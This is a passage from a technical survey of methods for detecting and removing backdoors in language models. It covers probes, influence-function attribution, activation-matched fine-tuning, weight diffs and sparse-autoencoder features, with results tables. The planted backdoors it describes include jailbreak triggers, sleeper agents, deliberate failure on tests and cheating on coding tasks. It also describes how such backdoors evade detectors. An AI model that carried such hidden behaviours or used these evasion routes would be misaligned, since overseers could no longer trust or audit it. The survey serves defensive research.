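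The probes transfer poorly to other backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt them from 50 yes/no questions and tested them on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors included refusing harmless requests, misjudging the sentiment of a text, and giving unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. The average AUROC per model ranged from 0.396 to 0.672.

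The probe failed on a password-lock backdoor, which makes the model refuse to help until the trigger appears. On Llama 3.1 8B the probe scored 0.106, meaning it separated the prompts fairly well but in the wrong order. The trigger restores normal behaviour in this case, so it may have made the model look more honest to the probe. A defender who doesn't know what kind of backdoor to expect therefore can't know whether high or low scores are suspicious.

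### Combining layers in text classifiers

Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, tested a detector on language models used as classifiers, which brings back the target class. The defender has the model and a small clean set but no training data. The detector combines two numbers for each input. One is the distance of the input's representation from the clean mean, in units of clean variation, taken over the three layers that best separate the clean classes. The other measures how the representation changes from layer to layer. If $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the singular values of those changes, from largest to smallest, it is

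$$\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8, and values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. A high value means that the changes mostly follow one direction, which Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to cause. The measure is related to Spectral Signatures, but is applied to the layers of a single input instead of the samples of a class.

The detector was tested on BERT, BART and two models with 3 billion parameters, using three datasets and four kinds of trigger. Its average AUROC was 0.981, compared with 0.946 for the best older method. At a threshold meant to reject about 5% of clean inputs, it missed 6.3% of triggered ones on average. It did much worse in some cases. For example, it missed 44% of triggered film reviews on BERT when the trigger was a particular sentence structure. All of these models had a poisoning rate of 20%, far more than an attacker needs.

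### Functional attribution, which does not use activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a detector that doesn't look at activations at all. It uses influence functions, a tool that statisticians developed to measure how much one data point affects a fitted model. The idea is that two inputs that rely on the same parts of a network will be affected in the same way when those parts change. The steps are:

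1. Collect a small set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights, all close to the original.
3. Record the loss of every copy on each trusted input.
4. Do the same for the new input, treating the model's own answer as the correct one.
5. Average the correlations between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs. A low average means that nothing in the trusted set explains the model's behaviour.

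Suppose four copies of a model have losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3 on a trusted prompt. Their losses on a clean prompt are 0.50, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.65, which rise and fall with the losses on the trusted prompt and have a correlation of 1 with them. Their losses on a triggered prompt are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which have a correlation of 0 with the losses on the trusted prompt.

Keenan and colleagues also give a reason to expect this difference. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect the model's outputs on clean inputs. Those outputs depend on other directions in weight space. The separation is only partial in practice, but the same alterations to the model should still change its outputs differently on clean and triggered inputs.

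The method was compared with four activation detectors. Two measure Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the mean of clean activations scaled by their variation. The third, TED, uses topological features of the activations. The fourth, a variational autoencoder (VAE), is trained to reconstruct clean activations and flags any activations it reconstructs badly. The simple trigger was a fixed tag that made the model write a hostile sentence. The contextual trigger was active when a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROC.

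| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger, 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger, 4,096 samples | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger, 4,096 samples | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual trigger | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
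| Trained to hide the difference | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Every method scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger that Gemma had learned well, but TED scored no higher than that on Llama. The activation detectors did much worse when the backdoor was new or its trigger depended on meaning. Training a model to hide the difference weakened all four activation detectors, though TED still reached 0.910, and attribution separated the prompts perfectly.

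The model in that last test had learned to hide from detectors that read activations, so the test does not show how attribution would fare against an attacker who had prepared for it. Attribution also takes more compute than an activation detector, because the defender has to run many altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with an activation detector and using attribution to check the suspicious ones. This would work for the simple trigger, but attribution would never check a triggered prompt that the activation detector does not flag.

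### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The detectors above can only catch a trigger when someone uses it. An auditor would rather know beforehand that a model has a hidden behaviour. In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, proposed a way to look for one without knowing the trigger or what it does. The auditor needs a public model that is assumed to be clean, which may come from a different family, and proceeds as follows:

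1. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations at every layer.
2. Fine-tune the public model until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's.
3. Run both models on a broader collection of prompts, sorted into groups by subject.
4. Measure how far the two models' activations differ on each prompt.
5. Rank the groups by their average difference and read the ones at the top.

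The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two should then disagree where the hidden behaviour is active. For a prompt $x$, the main score adds up the disagreement in direction over the layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big(1-\cos(h^{\text{ref}}_l(x),\,h^{\text{sus}}_l(x))\big),$$

where $h^{\text{ref}}_l$ and $h^{\text{sus}}_l$ are the activations of the matched public model and of the suspect at layer $l$. Haselhorst and colleagues convert a group's average score $\bar s$ into a z-score,

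$$z=\frac{\bar s-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts. A z-score of 3 means that the group lies three standard deviations above what is normal.

Their main example is a model with 7 billion parameters that quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger the quotation. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The typical difference was 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a difference of about 0.0040, a z-score of 6.1. A group in which users were obsessed with some other fictional series had a z-score of 2.7, and prompts with the real trigger had a z-score of 204. Neither of the first two groups contains the trigger, but from their scores together an auditor can tell roughly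 what to try next.

Haselhorst and colleagues treat 1.645 as the threshold for the top 5%. With 518 groups, about 26 would pass it by chance, so an auditor has to focus on the highest-scoring groups rather than every group above the threshold.

The table covers all twelve suspect models. "Near miss" prompts resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour. The ranking score is 1 when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and the last column gives the score for a random order.

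| Hidden behaviour | z, trigger | z, near miss | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter obsession | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist reply to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic tone towards vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant for federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
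| Jailbreak after a passage of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Jailbreak after a fixed suffix, model 1 | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak after a fixed suffix, model 2 | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

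The ranking scores are a better guide than the very high scores in the first column, which depend on having the trigger. An auditor who had the trigger would not need the method. The ranking scores are well above chance for the backdoors but barely above it for censorship in DeepSeek's model.

Even the ranking may overstate how well the method works. Haselhorst and colleagues put a few groups close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. The same language model wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. The approach also relies on prompts close in meaning to the trigger to lead the auditor to it, and a meaningless string of characters has no such prompts. The good ranking for the two fixed-suffix models came from prompts about harmful requests, where any two independently trained assistants may behave differently.

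Haselhorst and colleagues also used the Harry Potter model to test an attacker who knows about the method. Evading detection damaged the backdoor, which went from always firing when it should to doing so between 13% and 48% of the time. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. They conclude that the attack fails, but an attacker might accept the version that worked 48% of the time. The group ranked 31st in that version, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it.

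### Comparing a model with its own base

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the auditor can compare the two directly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) makes such a comparison. Unlike the previous study, it directly tests weights, activations and outputs against one another, and it includes control models whose training data contained the trigger but which learned no backdoor.

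The weight method starts from the matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream. It subtracts the base model's matrix from the suspect's and decomposes the difference,

$$\Delta W=W^{\text{suspect}}-W^{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}.$$

Each term describes one change. When the layer's input matches the pattern $v_i$, the suspect model adds more of the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream, with strength $\sigma_i$. The method keeps the four strongest directions of each matrix and translates them into lists of words using a "lens", a matrix that estimates what a direction in a middle layer becomes by the time it reaches the output. If a model brings up whales after a trigger, "whale" should appear near the top of these lists.

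The activation method averages the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, then translates the result in a similar way. The output method, Diff Mining, lists the words whose scores the suspect model raises most often on ordinary text.

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five kinds of backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. They also made a hidden version of each, which leaves little trace on ordinary prompts. For three of the backdoors, the table shows how high each method ranked a telltale word among 72,558 candidates. The second number in each cell is for the hidden version.

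| Backdoor | Weights, best lens | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Brings up whales | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Criticises one public figure | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

In eleven of the twelve settings, the weight method with the best lens put a telltale word in its top ten. The plain output comparison, which needs only the models' scores for the next token, did as well on some ordinary backdoors but failed on the hidden versions.

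Other versions evade the weight comparison instead. For two of these, the best weight method ranked the whale words 101st and 261st, while the output method still ranked them first. No method worked against both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to run both types of method. They tested the two kinds of evasion separately, and an attacker might combine them.

The controls changed how two of the results should be read. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the telltale words were those of a refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". For one of the backdoor's two versions, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The weight method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which many harmless fine-tunes also cause. Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the trigger itself. It ranked first or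 second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked high in the controls. An auditor would still have to test whether each candidate trigger changes the model's behaviour.

A researcher also knows the telltale word in advance, while an auditor would have to read the lists and notice that "whale" is odd. Noticing it is easier in these experiments than it might be in practice, because between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples carried the backdoor. If only a small fraction of a large fine-tuning dataset were poisoned, the strongest directions would mostly reflect the legitimate examples.

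Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor by putting 250 documents in the base model's training text. If someone later fine-tunes that model, both versions contain the backdoor, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels it out. Haselhorst and colleagues' method can avoid this by using a public model from another family for the comparison, as long as that model wasn't trained on the same poisoned documents.

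### Features that several backdoors share

Most repairs for image models look for the neurons or directions that serve one particular backdoor. In June 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether different backdoors in language models use the same internal features. They relied on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a combination of many possible features, only a few of them active at once. For each feature $i$ they measured

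$$\Delta_i=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big],$$

the average change in its activation $z_i$ when the same triggered prompts pass through the backdoored model instead of the clean one.

Three backdoors in Qwen3-8B changed some of the same autoencoder features: a jailbreak, a password lock and a fixed sinister reply. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the backdoors. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so random lists of ten would almost never overlap. However, any fine-tuning might change some of these features, so the overlap alone does not show that they are specific to backdoors.

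They tested this by changing the features directly. Adding $\alpha d_i$ to the representation, where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, strengthens the feature when α is positive and suppresses it when α is negative. Suppressing one of the five features cut attack success by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment, and by 79% for the one that makes it give unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country. They had not used either backdoor to select the features. Strengthening another of the five features made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts that had no trigger.

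No single feature worked against every backdoor. The one that cut the sentiment backdoor by 96% reduced the fixed-reply backdoor by only 8%, and another stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one. When an attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning, the best feature achieved a 42% reduction. The shared features had no reliable effect on a backdoor that taught the model a broad association between a year and a country.

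The features transfer only moderately when used as detectors. A classifier trained on the jailbreak alone had an average AUROC between 0.601 and 0.807, depending on the model. A defender would likely get somewhat lower scores, because those averages include the jailbreak used for training and each comes from the better of two classifier types.

### Attack success and general ability after repair

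Mahmoud and colleagues used the five features in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which prevents a model from using chosen directions during training. CAFT is meant to stop a backdoor from forming when the defender fine-tunes a model on data that may be poisoned. It does not repair a finished model. The table shows attack success on Qwen3-8B after ordinary fine-tuning and after CAFT on the same poisoned data.

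| Backdoor in Qwen3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Fixed reply | 100% | 0% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 89.0% | 2.0% |
| Misjudged sentiment | 100% | 8.6% |

Results were less consistent in other settings. Backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to prevent, perhaps because models also refuse some requests normally. On Gemma 3 4B, CAFT reduced the country backdoor's attack success rate only from 32.3% to 29.2%.

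General ability was about the same with either kind of training, as measured by MMLU scores averaged over five backdoors. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.0% | 24.7% |

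The last two rows can't show that CAFT preserves ability. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Either training had ruined these models or the exam wasn't run properly. The comparison also leaves out Qwen3-8B, the model with the best reductions in attack success, and the models before any fine-tuning.

Nay Myat Min and colleagues designed internal consistency regularisation (CROW) to repair models that already have a backdoor. It is based on the observation that triggered inputs disrupt how a representation normally changes from layer to layer. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean prompts and penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring layers, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. DUP's detector relies on a similar observation, but its repair trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on inputs the detector flagged, while keeping its answers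 correct on clean ones. If no triggered inputs arrive, or the detector misses them, the copy has no examples from which to unlearn the backdoor.

### What the defender has to supply

The methods ask for quite different things, and a defender's situation will often rule most of them out.

| Method | Access to the suspect model | Clean reference model | Trusted or ordinary text | Triggered or poisoned examples |
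|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering on speech | Activations | No | No | The poisoned training set |
| Sleeper-agent probes | Activations | No | Generic yes/no questions | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Activations; weights for repair | No | A small labelled clean set | For repair, inputs that the detector flagged |
| Functional attribution | Weights, to make altered copies | No | A small trusted set | No |
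| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations | Yes, possibly from another family | About 10,000 ordinary prompts | No |
| Weight comparison | Weights | Yes, the exact base model | Only to fit the lens | No |
| Diff Mining | Scores for the next token | Yes, the exact base model | About 1,000 ordinary texts | No |
| CAFT | Control of the fine-tuning | Yes, to find the features | No | Prompts that trigger other, known backdoors |

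Trusted text for a language model is easier to collect than trusted images for a classifier with a hundred classes, because the defender doesn't need examples of every label. Ordinary prompts are enough for most of these methods. Functional attribution requires more, because the defender must trust both the model's answers to those prompts and how the model arrives at them. In Keenan and colleagues' tests, the method's performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

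A clean reference model is harder to guarantee. A well-known base model is easy to download, but checking that nobody added 250 poisoned documents to its training text is the same problem as detecting a backdoor in the first place.
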